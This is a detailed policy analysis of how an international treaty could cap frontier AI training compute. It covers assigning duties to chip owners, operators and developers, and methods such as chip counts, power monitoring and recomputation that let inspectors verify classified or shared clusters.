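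The developer makes most of the decisions that affect how dangerous a model will be. It chooses the data, the size of the training run and the safeguards, and it decides who gets the weights. Oracle can tell from its records how many chips OpenAI used at Abilene, but it can't remove instructions for growing a virus from the training data. The risk also moves with the model, so a rule that covered only the Abilene cluster wouldn't apply to anything done with GPT-6 Astra in Amazon's cloud.

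A developer also knows its plans before anyone else does. The European Commission (2025) reasons in its guidelines on the AI Act that companies have to set aside computing power before a large training run, so they can estimate the total in advance. If the estimate is below the Act's threshold, they must keep checking their actual use in case it rises above that level. A treaty that copied this would give other states notice before training began.

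Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, go further and argue that American law should regulate large AI companies as a whole, rather than particular models or uses. They point out that some dangers don't come from any one model. For example, a company might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Their sample law covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year developing general-purpose AI. They expect this rule to need fewer updates than a FLOP threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models.

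A spending test would suit a treaty less well. Other states can't check an intelligence agency's secret budget, and a national laboratory that trains on its own supercomputer may spend little that looks like AI research. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that tests based on a company's characteristics can unintentionally cover large firms from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan avoid most of that problem by counting only AI spending, but someone would still have to decide which spending counts. A treaty should probably use FLOP instead and make the developer responsible for the count.

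### A model trained to an agency's order

It can be hard to say who the developer is when an agency pays a company to train a model. The agency may specify the purpose and supply the data, while the company designs the model and runs the training.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the EU would treat a customer that orders a model and puts it on the market as the model's provider. This rule would cover a bank that sells access to a model it ordered, but it might bind nobody if an agency kept the model for its own staff. *California SB 53* (2025) could bind the company that trained the model, and perhaps the agency for initiating the training, if the law applied to public agencies.

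A treaty could bind both the company that trains the model and the government agency that orders it. The company knows the FLOP count, and the agency knows what the model is for. If the treaty bound only the customer and exempted governments, a company could avoid the treaty by asking a friendly agency to order a model that the company wanted to train anyway.

Coverage should begin when either the company or the government agency reserves the computing power, because a training run on 100,000 GPUs might finish within a week. The company's duties could end once it had handed over the weights and deleted its own copies, leaving the agency responsible for the model.

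### A model trained jointly

Public laboratories and companies have trained models together, as Peng Cheng Laboratory and Huawei did with PanGu-α. When a consortium builds a model, the EU usually treats the coordinator or the consortium itself as the provider, depending on the facts and the contracts. Other states may be unable to see those contracts if a partner is a weapons laboratory.

Partners could also try to split the computing total between them. SB 53 refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". If a laboratory and a company each contributed 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to a run of 1.6 × 10²⁶, each might argue that it had stayed below the law's threshold of 10²⁶. A court might well reject the argument, but a treaty could prevent it by counting the whole run towards the total of every organisation that helped direct it. This would exclude firms that only supplied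 chips. The company would then have the same duties whether or not the laboratory was public, and a partner that left halfway would still be responsible for the training up to that point.

If the partners came from two countries, both governments would report the same run. A shared reference number would stop the treaty body from counting it twice.

### Further training on classified data

Suppose a treaty requires states to report and get approval for any training above 10²⁶ FLOP. A company trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on a commercial cluster and obtains approval. An agency then copies the weights into a classified region and trains the model further on secret data, using 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The 100,000 GPUs that Amazon and Nvidia plan to install for classified work could complete this further training in about three days.

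The second run accounts for about 9% of the total, which is a lot for an agency adapting a finished model but not for a developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite estimates that the stages after the main run now take 10% to 20% of the computing that goes into a leading model.

If the treaty counts each run separately, the company's run needs approval and the agency's run, at half the limit, doesn't. The agency could do the same the following week, starting from the new weights. A company could also split its training this way from the beginning. Six runs of about 9.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, each continuing from the last, total 5.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and none would need approval, so a limit on single runs would do little to limit the total computation used to train a model.

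If the treaty counts all the compute that went into a model, the total for the agency's version is 5.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so it needs approval. Splitting the work into smaller runs no longer avoids the need for approval. But the model had passed the limit before the agency received it, so even the smallest change, such as an hour of training to make it write dates in the military style, would need approval. If the company had published the weights, the rule would also apply to every hobbyist who adjusted them.

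Drafters would therefore need a second threshold for later training. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, proposed one for President Biden's order on AI. They would count fine-tuning once it exceeded 15% of the original compute, because the evidence they reviewed showed a measurable improvement, of about 2%, at 14.4%. They also describe the trigger in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have covered anyone who fine-tuned a very large model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at a cost of more than $10 million. Above the EU's line of one third, the new provider has to document only its own changes, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has a fixed limit for post-training, its term for any training after the main run. Applied to the example, these thresholds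 give very different results:

| Threshold for later training | Amount in this example | Would it catch the agency's run? |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines: one third of the original | 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP | No |
| Pistillo and Villalobos: 15% of the original | 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | No |
| SB 1047: fixed amount, plus a cost test | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes, at a cost of roughly $35 million |
| Scher and colleagues: fixed amount | 10²³ FLOP | Yes, it is 500 times the limit |

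The cost assumes $2 an hour for an H100 that runs at 40% of its peak 8-bit speed.

Percentage limits work badly here because they allow more extra training on larger models. Under the EU's threshold, an agency could add 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to this model, which is more than the treaty would let anyone use for a new model without approval. A fixed limit, such as 10²⁵ FLOP, would be stricter for the largest models, which matter most. It would have to apply to the total training since the last approval, because otherwise an agency could also split this training into runs that each stay under the limit.

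The result also shouldn't depend on whose staff start the job. Under the Commission's guidelines, later training by the original provider, or on its behalf, counts as part of the same model, but different rules apply to training by anyone else. In the example, the EU would count 5.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP if the company's cleared engineers did the work for the company, but would apply the one-third test if the agency's engineers did it, even if the weights and data were identical. A treaty could avoid this by attaching the compute count to the model, so that whoever received the weights also received a record of the compute used to train them.

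Adding up the compute is simple in principle. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, follows the EU's method of estimating each stage from the chips' running time and adding the results. The hardest figure to determine is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve. *Thomson* puts it at 85% for one stage but at 35%, give or take 16.5 percentage points, for another. With the same relative uncertainty, the agency's 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP could be anything from 2.6 × 10²⁵ to 7.4 × 10²⁵. That hardly affects the model's total, but it means the run could fall on either side of SB 1047's trigger.

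### A commercial model that the armed forces adopt

A model may also be put to military use without further training, as OpenAI's models apparently were at Los Alamos. OpenAI remains the developer and the FLOP count stays the same. The original training run should stay in the treaty's records, because otherwise a company could get it removed by selling one copy of the model to a defense ministry.

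It is harder to say how long OpenAI should be responsible for the copy. The European Commission expects providers of the most capable models to keep assessing risks throughout a model's life, including its release and use. A company can't do that for a copy on a network it can't access. Its duties for the copy could reasonably end when it hands over the weights, provided it has recorded who received them and how much compute was used to train them. The state would then have to declare any further training.

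Conversely, a company could take over and sell a model that a government trained in secret. On the day it takes over, the company should have to declare all the compute used to develop the model.

But the armed forces can improve a model's performance without training it. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more computation to answer each question can usually replace about a hundredfold increase in training computation. An agency with a large cluster could do this, and none of that extra computation would be recorded under a treaty that covers only training. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that controls on inference would have to be more invasive than controls on training, which is one of their reasons for wanting to stop training early.

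### What the developer leaves out

A rule that relies on the developer alone also lets the developer count its own computing. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that a FLOP threshold leaves open whether to include the computing used to generate artificial training data, whether to count the repeated part twice when a run fails and restarts from a saved copy, and whether to include experiments with methods that brought no improvement. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that models may soon keep learning after release, which would make it hard to say where one model ended and the next began.

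These problems, which Ball and Ramakrishnan take as a reason to give up on compute thresholds, are at least as good a reason to involve the operator. A treaty could count every chip-hour that went into a model, including failed and repeated work, and the operator's records would supply most of the figures. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, one advantage of training compute is that those who run or monitor the facilities may be able to verify it. When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions in SB 53, the law also requires it to consider whether outsiders could check who is covered.

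A company could also divide its training among subsidiaries. SB 53 adds up the revenue of affiliated companies, but its definition of a frontier developer doesn't mention their computing power. A treaty would need to add up both across affiliates. Unlike a large cluster, a developer can also go unnoticed, because a secret program or a new start-up won't appear on anyone's list until it declares itself.

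### Dividing the duties

The alternative is to cover every large cluster under a state's jurisdiction or control, public or private, and to divide the work among the parties. Scher and colleagues already propose the broad coverage, and others have proposed duties for owners, operators and developers separately. No published text appears to combine them in the following way, so the details are a suggestion:

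- The owner registers the chips, their location and any sale or lease.
- The operator meters the chip-hours that each customer uses and keeps the records.
- The developer declares each large run before it starts, along with the compute already behind the model, and answers for the model afterwards.
- A government can claim an exemption for part of a cluster while it alone uses that part, for a period that it declares in advance.

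A "large" cluster could be one at least as fast as 1,000 H100s. A cluster of that size would take about four years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% efficiency, so a developer using only smaller clusters would need many of them to train a model above the limit. A much lower threshold would be hard to enforce, since Scher and colleagues are already unsure how easily inspectors could find data centers with 1,000 chips.

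Dividing the duties would also help when a cluster and its developer are in different countries. For an OpenAI run at Stargate UAE, the UAE would be responsible for the register and the meter, and the United States for OpenAI's declaration. The treaty body could compare the UAE's records with the declaration, so both governments would usually have to cooperate to get a false report past it, though two close allies might do that.

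The exemption uses the same test as the one for government ships. It would excuse the government from describing its computing jobs, but not from registering the chips, metering their use or obeying the limit on training. A wider exemption would be too generous, because 100,000 GPUs could complete about fifteen training runs at the limit in 90 days.

The drafters would have to decide whether government use includes contractors' jobs in Amazon's Secret region. The exemption could cover contractors working on a government's behalf, but not those developing products to sell to others. A government could also keep renewing its 90-day exemption forever, so the treaty might need to cap the number of chips each state could exempt at once.

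### Cost, secrecy and refusal

Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets. Most of those costs would come from banning large runs and moving small clusters into monitored buildings, and the combined rule requires neither. Their draft also covers any cluster larger than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025. The combined rule's threshold is 1,000 H100s, which would cost about $31 million at the same price, so most small firms and universities would fall below it. Large cloud companies already meter their customers to bill them. The drawback of the higher threshold is that ten unregistered clusters of 900 H100s could together perform 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over five months, if a developer found a way to link them.

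Secrecy is a more serious objection. Even a bare register would show how many AI chips an intelligence agency has, and the meter would show when it was using them. A record of the compute behind a model might reveal which company had supplied it. Scher and colleagues accept some risk of leaks, though they would forbid inspectors from removing storage devices. The combined rule could require less during an exempt period, perhaps only a total for the whole partition after the period ended. That would protect the agency well, but rivals would learn only how much training could have taken place. They would have little reason to believe the agency had obeyed the limit unless they had another way to check.

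Military powers might refuse to join. Scher and colleagues expect the permanent members of the UN Security Council to sign only if a treaty serves their security and economic interests, and they judged in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to stop. They argue that leaders would change their minds if they understood that one country's mistake could kill everyone. They also note that naval powers agreed in 1922 to scrap dozens of large warships. This precedent shows that states will sometimes give up weapons they already have, although warships are much easier to count than training runs.

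A government that doesn't share their fears would need another reason to join. The combined rule would at least require less of it than a halt would, and it could start with the register alone, in line with the gradual approach that Scher and colleagues recommend. Some military powers would probably still refuse to let anyone meter their classified clusters. A treaty that left those clusters unmetered would bind mainly companies, which could try to move their largest runs there.

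### Five clusters under four rules

The table below compares the combined rule with three simpler rules, which put every duty on the owner, the operator or the developer alone. The comparison assumes that each simpler rule exempts government bodies and treats contractors such as UT-Battelle as private.

| Case | Owner rule | Operator rule | Developer rule | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's half of Lux | Exempt if DOE owns the chips, covered if a company does | Covers UT-Battelle | Covers AMD or any company that trains a model there | Owner registers, UT-Battelle meters, the company answers for its model. No exemption while companies share the machine |
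| OpenAI models on Venado | Exempt, since the government owns the machine | Covers the laboratory's contractor, which may have no training to report | Covers OpenAI for the original training | Chips stay on the register and the meter runs. OpenAI answers for the original training, and the laboratory must declare any more |
| Fine-tuning in a classified Amazon region | Covers Amazon, which may not know what the job is | Covers Amazon, which may not be allowed to report it | Exempt if the agency directs the training, covered if a company does | Amazon registers and meters. Whoever directs the training adds it to the model's total, and the agency can keep the details secret for a declared period |
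| A tenant at Fort Bliss | Covers the tenant or whichever company owns the chips | Covers the tenant or its cloud company | Covers the tenant if it trains a model | The same duties as on private land. The Army could claim an exemption only for its own portion |
| A developer on IndiaAI chips | Covers the private cloud company | Covers the same company | Covers the start-up, despite its subsidy | The cloud company registers and meters, and the start-up answers for its model |

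## Can inspectors check a shared cluster without seeing classified work?

Under the combined rule, a government could keep its jobs secret, but other states would still want evidence that none of those jobs was a training run above the limit. Their inspectors would have to find that evidence without reading the agency's code or data.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this kind of task into four checks. Inspectors must confirm that the operator ran the jobs it declared, that those jobs obeyed the rules, that it ran no other jobs on the same cluster, and that it has no large cluster elsewhere. A state that wanted to cheat would do so where the checks are weakest, so the chance of catching it is roughly the chance that the weakest check would. On a shared cluster, the weakest is likely to be the third, because an agency with an exemption doesn't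 describe its jobs.

### What a count of the chips can prove

Inspectors can start by counting chips. They compare the serial numbers in the racks with the register, then install seals and cameras so that nobody can add or remove chips between visits. They learn the number, type and location of the chips but nothing about the jobs running on them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", though it takes a lot of labour and can't be continuous. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight detailed proposals and found on-site inspectors in seven.

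Satellites can't replace the visit, because a closed hall inside a much larger site wouldn't stand out. A count at one site also can't rule out chips elsewhere. According to Epoch AI's figures, which Koopmanschap and Barten cite, researchers had traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, leaving about 4.5 million untraced.

A count does limit how much training could have happened. Suppose a center has 100,000 chips and closes 10,000 of them to inspectors. Each chip performs about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the 16-bit speed of an Nvidia Blackwell GPU, and training uses 40% of that. The closed partition could then perform:

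10,000 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second

It would reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold, in about 1.1 million seconds, or 13 days. The time changes in proportion to the size of the partition:

| Chips closed to inspectors | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | Most FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 129 days | 3.5 years | 7 × 10²⁴ |
| 5,000 | 26 days | 257 days | 3.5 × 10²⁵ |
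| 10,000 | 13 days | 129 days | 7 × 10²⁵ |
| 50,000 | 2.6 days | 26 days | 3.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 100,000 | 1.3 days | 13 days | 7 × 10²⁶ |

If the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP and an exemption lasts 90 days, a partition of up to about 14,000 chips couldn't finish a prohibited run in time, so inspectors would need to know only the number of chips. But drafters should probably assume that the agency runs its chips at 8-bit precision and full peak speed. Each chip could then do five times as much computation, which reduces the safe size to about 2,900. The agency could also save the weights and continue training after renewing the exemption. Over a full year, the safe size is about 3,500 chips under the original assumptions and 700 at 8-bit precision and full peak speed.

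Intelligence agencies are unlikely to accept 700 chips when Amazon and Nvidia plan to install 100,000 for classified work. A larger partition would need its own meter to show how much capacity the agency used. In 90 days, 50,000 chips supply 108 million chip-hours, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 31 million. The agency would have to show that for at least 77 million chip-hours, the chips were doing something else or were switched off.

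Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this compute accounting. They warn that the totals may not match exactly, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. A run declared at 10²⁵ FLOP might have used 1.5 × 10²⁵. The accounts would need a margin for this, which could hide some undeclared computing.

### Reading the power supply

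A power meter shows how hard the chips are working without revealing the data, but its readings alone are weak evidence of how much computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured Nvidia A100 GPUs and calculated how much hidden work power readings could not rule out if the operator was trying to defeat the audit. In the worst case, it was more than the machine's declared capacity. When inspectors could also rerun the declared work under the strictest conditions, it fell to about 6% of declared capacity. If that held for a center with 100,000 chips, the hidden work could occupy about 6,000 of them, which could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in three weeks.

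The pattern of a cluster's electricity use can be more informative than the amount. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors get brief access to the code, confirm that the chips are doing permitted work, and record the electrical pattern. They could then compare later readings with the recording without looking at the code again.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a version of this on one Nvidia H200. A probe around the GPU's supply cable recorded 23.4 hours of current, and software learned the pattern of permitted inference and idling. The software flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples of training, including training disguised in five ways. When run continuously, it caught all 188 hidden episodes in the test, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

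This is a good result, but it comes from a single GPU and a model with only 168 million weights. At the same rate, separate monitors on 10,000 GPUs would raise more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine the readings before acting on them. Kimpson also did not test an operator who adjusted the disguise to beat this monitor. And the method depends on an honest, complete recording of the permitted work. If the recording is faulty, the monitor can fail, sometimes without warning.

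An agency may not want to show inspectors its code even once. It could offer a public model for the recording instead, but its secret jobs would then have to resemble that model closely enough to avoid setting off alarms.

The meter's location also matters. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models the reading at a whole site as a fixed overhead plus the changing demand of the AI work. Between the chips and the meter are power supplies, distribution equipment and perhaps batteries, which can smooth out part of the pattern. Placing a probe beside each chip avoids much of this smoothing, but somebody has to install thousands of probes inside the secret hall.

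### Limiting and recording network traffic

Inspectors could instead restrict what the secret partition can do. Scher and Thiergart describe dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to everything outside. The slow connections would still carry answers to users but would delay a large training run. Inspectors could check the wiring and watch it with cameras without seeing any code.

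This would suit an agency that mainly wants to run finished models. At the speed used above, one group of 128 chips would need about two years and nine months to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. A partition of 10,000 chips could be split into 78 such groups, and the agency could keep all its questions and answers secret. It could still do small amounts of fine-tuning, since one group can perform 10²² FLOP in about a day. However, Scher and Thiergart caution that the restriction could hamper permitted work with images and video, and that new methods of training over slow connections could weaken it.

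Another method records everything that crosses the boundary of the data center. Harack and colleagues proposed this "digital perimeter", and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) later presented a design for a device to implement it. The device calculates a hash of the data, a short code that changes if the data changes but can't be used to reconstruct it. The inspectors receive only the hashes, while the operator keeps the original data. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random, and the operator must send the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it against the declared jobs.

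A modest sample would be enough to find widespread lying. If 0.1% of the records are false, the chance that 3,200 random checks find at least one is 1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 96%. The device that Cankaya and colleagues propose is meant to stop the results of a hidden run from leaving unnoticed, but they acknowledge that it doesn't directly prevent the run. It would therefore reveal less about a model that an agency both trained and used inside the partition. The agency would also have to send secret data to the facility whenever the inspectors chose one of its records.

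### Security features in the chip and beside it

On some chips, secure boot and confidential computing can together give inspectors a signed statement of which program the chip ran. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software.

Companies already sell versions of these features. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute used some of them in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit, to run confidential safety tests on an AI model. But a pilot between willing partners is a much easier test than a treaty between rivals, and Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions of the features. China would also have to trust security features that an American company designed.

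Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, are meant to let inspectors check a shared cluster without seeing classified work. A "guarantee processor" sits beside each AI chip in an enclosure that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could count operations, keep records for inspectors, or block connections to other chips.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss how rival states might come to trust such a device. They could design it together and justify every choice, or each side could supply its own processor and the device would lock if the processors disagreed. Both sides would also watch the factories and test finished devices at random. If they tested one in 1,000, and the test always worked, they would have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 doctored devices. By the same formula,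 they would almost certainly catch a batch of 10,000.

### Recomputing part of a job

Inspectors can check a training run most directly by repeating part of it. During the run, the operator saves the weights at regular intervals and records the data, settings and random numbers it used. Inspectors pick a few intervals, rerun the training from the saved weights, and compare the results. If they match, the operator probably did the training it declared.

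Inspectors could check a run by recomputing only part of it. A facility with 1,000 chips like those in the example could recompute 1% of a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 13 days. The facility would report only whether the results matched, but both sides would have to believe that nothing else could leak out. That is a lot to ask for classified work, because the agency would have to bring its weights and training data into a building that a rival's experts had also examined. Scher and Thiergart write that in some possible futures such material would probably be comparable in sensitivity to the locations of nuclear weapons.

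Repeating a job would confirm what the agency declared, but it couldn't reveal a job that the agency left out. Inspectors would still need the chip count and the meter to find gaps in the accounts.

States could also rely on people. Baker and colleagues count six "layers" of verification. Three are technical: features on the chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. These last three need little preparation, but it isn't clear how well they would work. Only a few people may know about a secret run, and secrecy laws would bind them.

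### Which methods are ready

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated how long each method would take to develop. The table gives their estimates, counted from that date, except where another source is cited.

| Method | What inspectors would learn | Estimated time | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Number, type and location | Under 1 year | Arms inspectors do similar work |
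| Comparing power with a recording | Whether the work still looks like permitted work | Under 2 years | Kimpson tested it on one GPU |
| Limiting connections between groups | That no group could join a large run | Under 1 year | A proposal that could mostly use existing equipment |
| Hashing outside traffic | Codes for all data going in and out | A few months for a demonstration device (Cankaya and colleagues, June 2026) | A detailed design |
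| Confidential computing | Which program a chip ran | 1–4 years | Commercial versions and the UK pilot |
| FlexHEGs | Whatever both sides agree the processor should report | 2–5 years | Designs and related security products |
| Recomputing samples | Whether a declared job took place | 1–5 years | Research protocols |

A short estimate doesn't mean a method is ready for a treaty. Scher and Thiergart estimated that a government could have minimal versions in months and sturdier ones in a few years if it made the work a priority, which no government appears to have done. Baker and colleagues concluded in July 2025 that states could probably get around the technical layers until researchers made substantial progress. The 2026 tests are part of that progress, but none of those described here ran on a large cluster with a classified partition.

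### Why other computing gets in the way

Many shared sites also do work other than AI, which makes their power readings harder to interpret. They may store databases, run websites or simulate the weather. Suppose the center with 100,000 AI chips draws about 200 megawatts for them and another 50 megawatts for ordinary servers on the same meter. If the ordinary servers' demand rises or falls by a fifth, the total changes by 10 megawatts, as much as 5,000 AI chips use. Those chips could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in 26 days. Mixing old and new AI chips causes a similar problem, because they use different amounts of power for the same work.

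Separate meters help if the ordinary servers have their own power feed, but not when the AI chips also do other work, as on Lux, where one project forecasts river flow. Inspectors would have to verify that such a job was a simulation, perhaps by reading its code or repeating part of it. But at a weapons laboratory, the simulations may be even more secret than the AI work.

Scher and Thiergart therefore propose building AI data centers apart from other computing. This would also make enforcement easier, because a government could cut the power to an AI site without shutting down, for example, a hospital's records. They also want AI centers kept away from sensitive military sites, because an inspector who comes to count chips might see sensitive military work. They estimate that states could adopt both practices within one to two years. The US Army, however, is offering land on its bases for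 commercial data centers.

Separation would be expensive at sites that already share a building. The Abilene venture was worth $15 billion for eight buildings of up to 50,000 GPUs each, or about $37,500 per GPU, presumably without the chips. At that price, a new building for 10,000 chips would cost about $375 million, plus guards and a new security approval. A month of lost computing time would cost much less, about $14 million at $2 an hour for each chip.

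On Lux, separation would mainly reduce flexibility. If OLCF divided the servers permanently between the public and paid halves, each half would have about 2,000 GPUs, and OLCF could no longer offer a company 3,200 GPUs for eighteen days. At Fort Bliss, separation would be far less burdensome if the Army decided on it before construction, though the Army might have to forgo receiving computing power as rent.

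### Three ways to arrange a site

States could put secret and commercial AI on separate sites. Inspectors could then examine the commercial site thoroughly, with much less risk of seeing military secrets. But the government's site would be entirely closed to them and might hold 100,000 chips, so it would still need a size limit or a meter. This design suits new sites best.

A second option is to keep the chips where they are and give the secret partition its own walls, power feed and network. Inspectors would count the chips before the exemption began, seal the hall, and read a meter at its boundary. They would also have to check the connections to the rest of the site, because otherwise the operator could combine the 10,000 closed chips with the other 90,000 in a larger run. A small partition would need little more. A large one would also need limits on its internal connections or detailed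 accounts of its chip-hours. The arrangement could work in a hall at Fort Bliss, but on Lux, OLCF would have to keep the partition the same size during the exemption.

The third design opens the whole site to inspectors under managed access, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. It would need less rebuilding than the other designs, and Scher and colleagues note some precedent for frequent visits: START I, a treaty that limited American and Soviet nuclear weapons, led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. Unlike a missile, however, a computation can be gone by the time inspectors arrive. A partition of 10,000 chips could perform 10²⁵ FLOP between two monthly visits. Managed access is therefore better for counting chips and checking seals than for finding out what the chips ran.

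For most existing shared sites, the best choice is probably a metered partition, with occasional visits under managed access to check the chip count and the meter. This would work well for a few thousand chips, or for more if they were split into small groups that only ran finished models. If a government wanted to use 50,000 chips for secret training, even below the limit, rivals would have little reason to believe its figures until there was a facility that both sides trusted to recompute the work.
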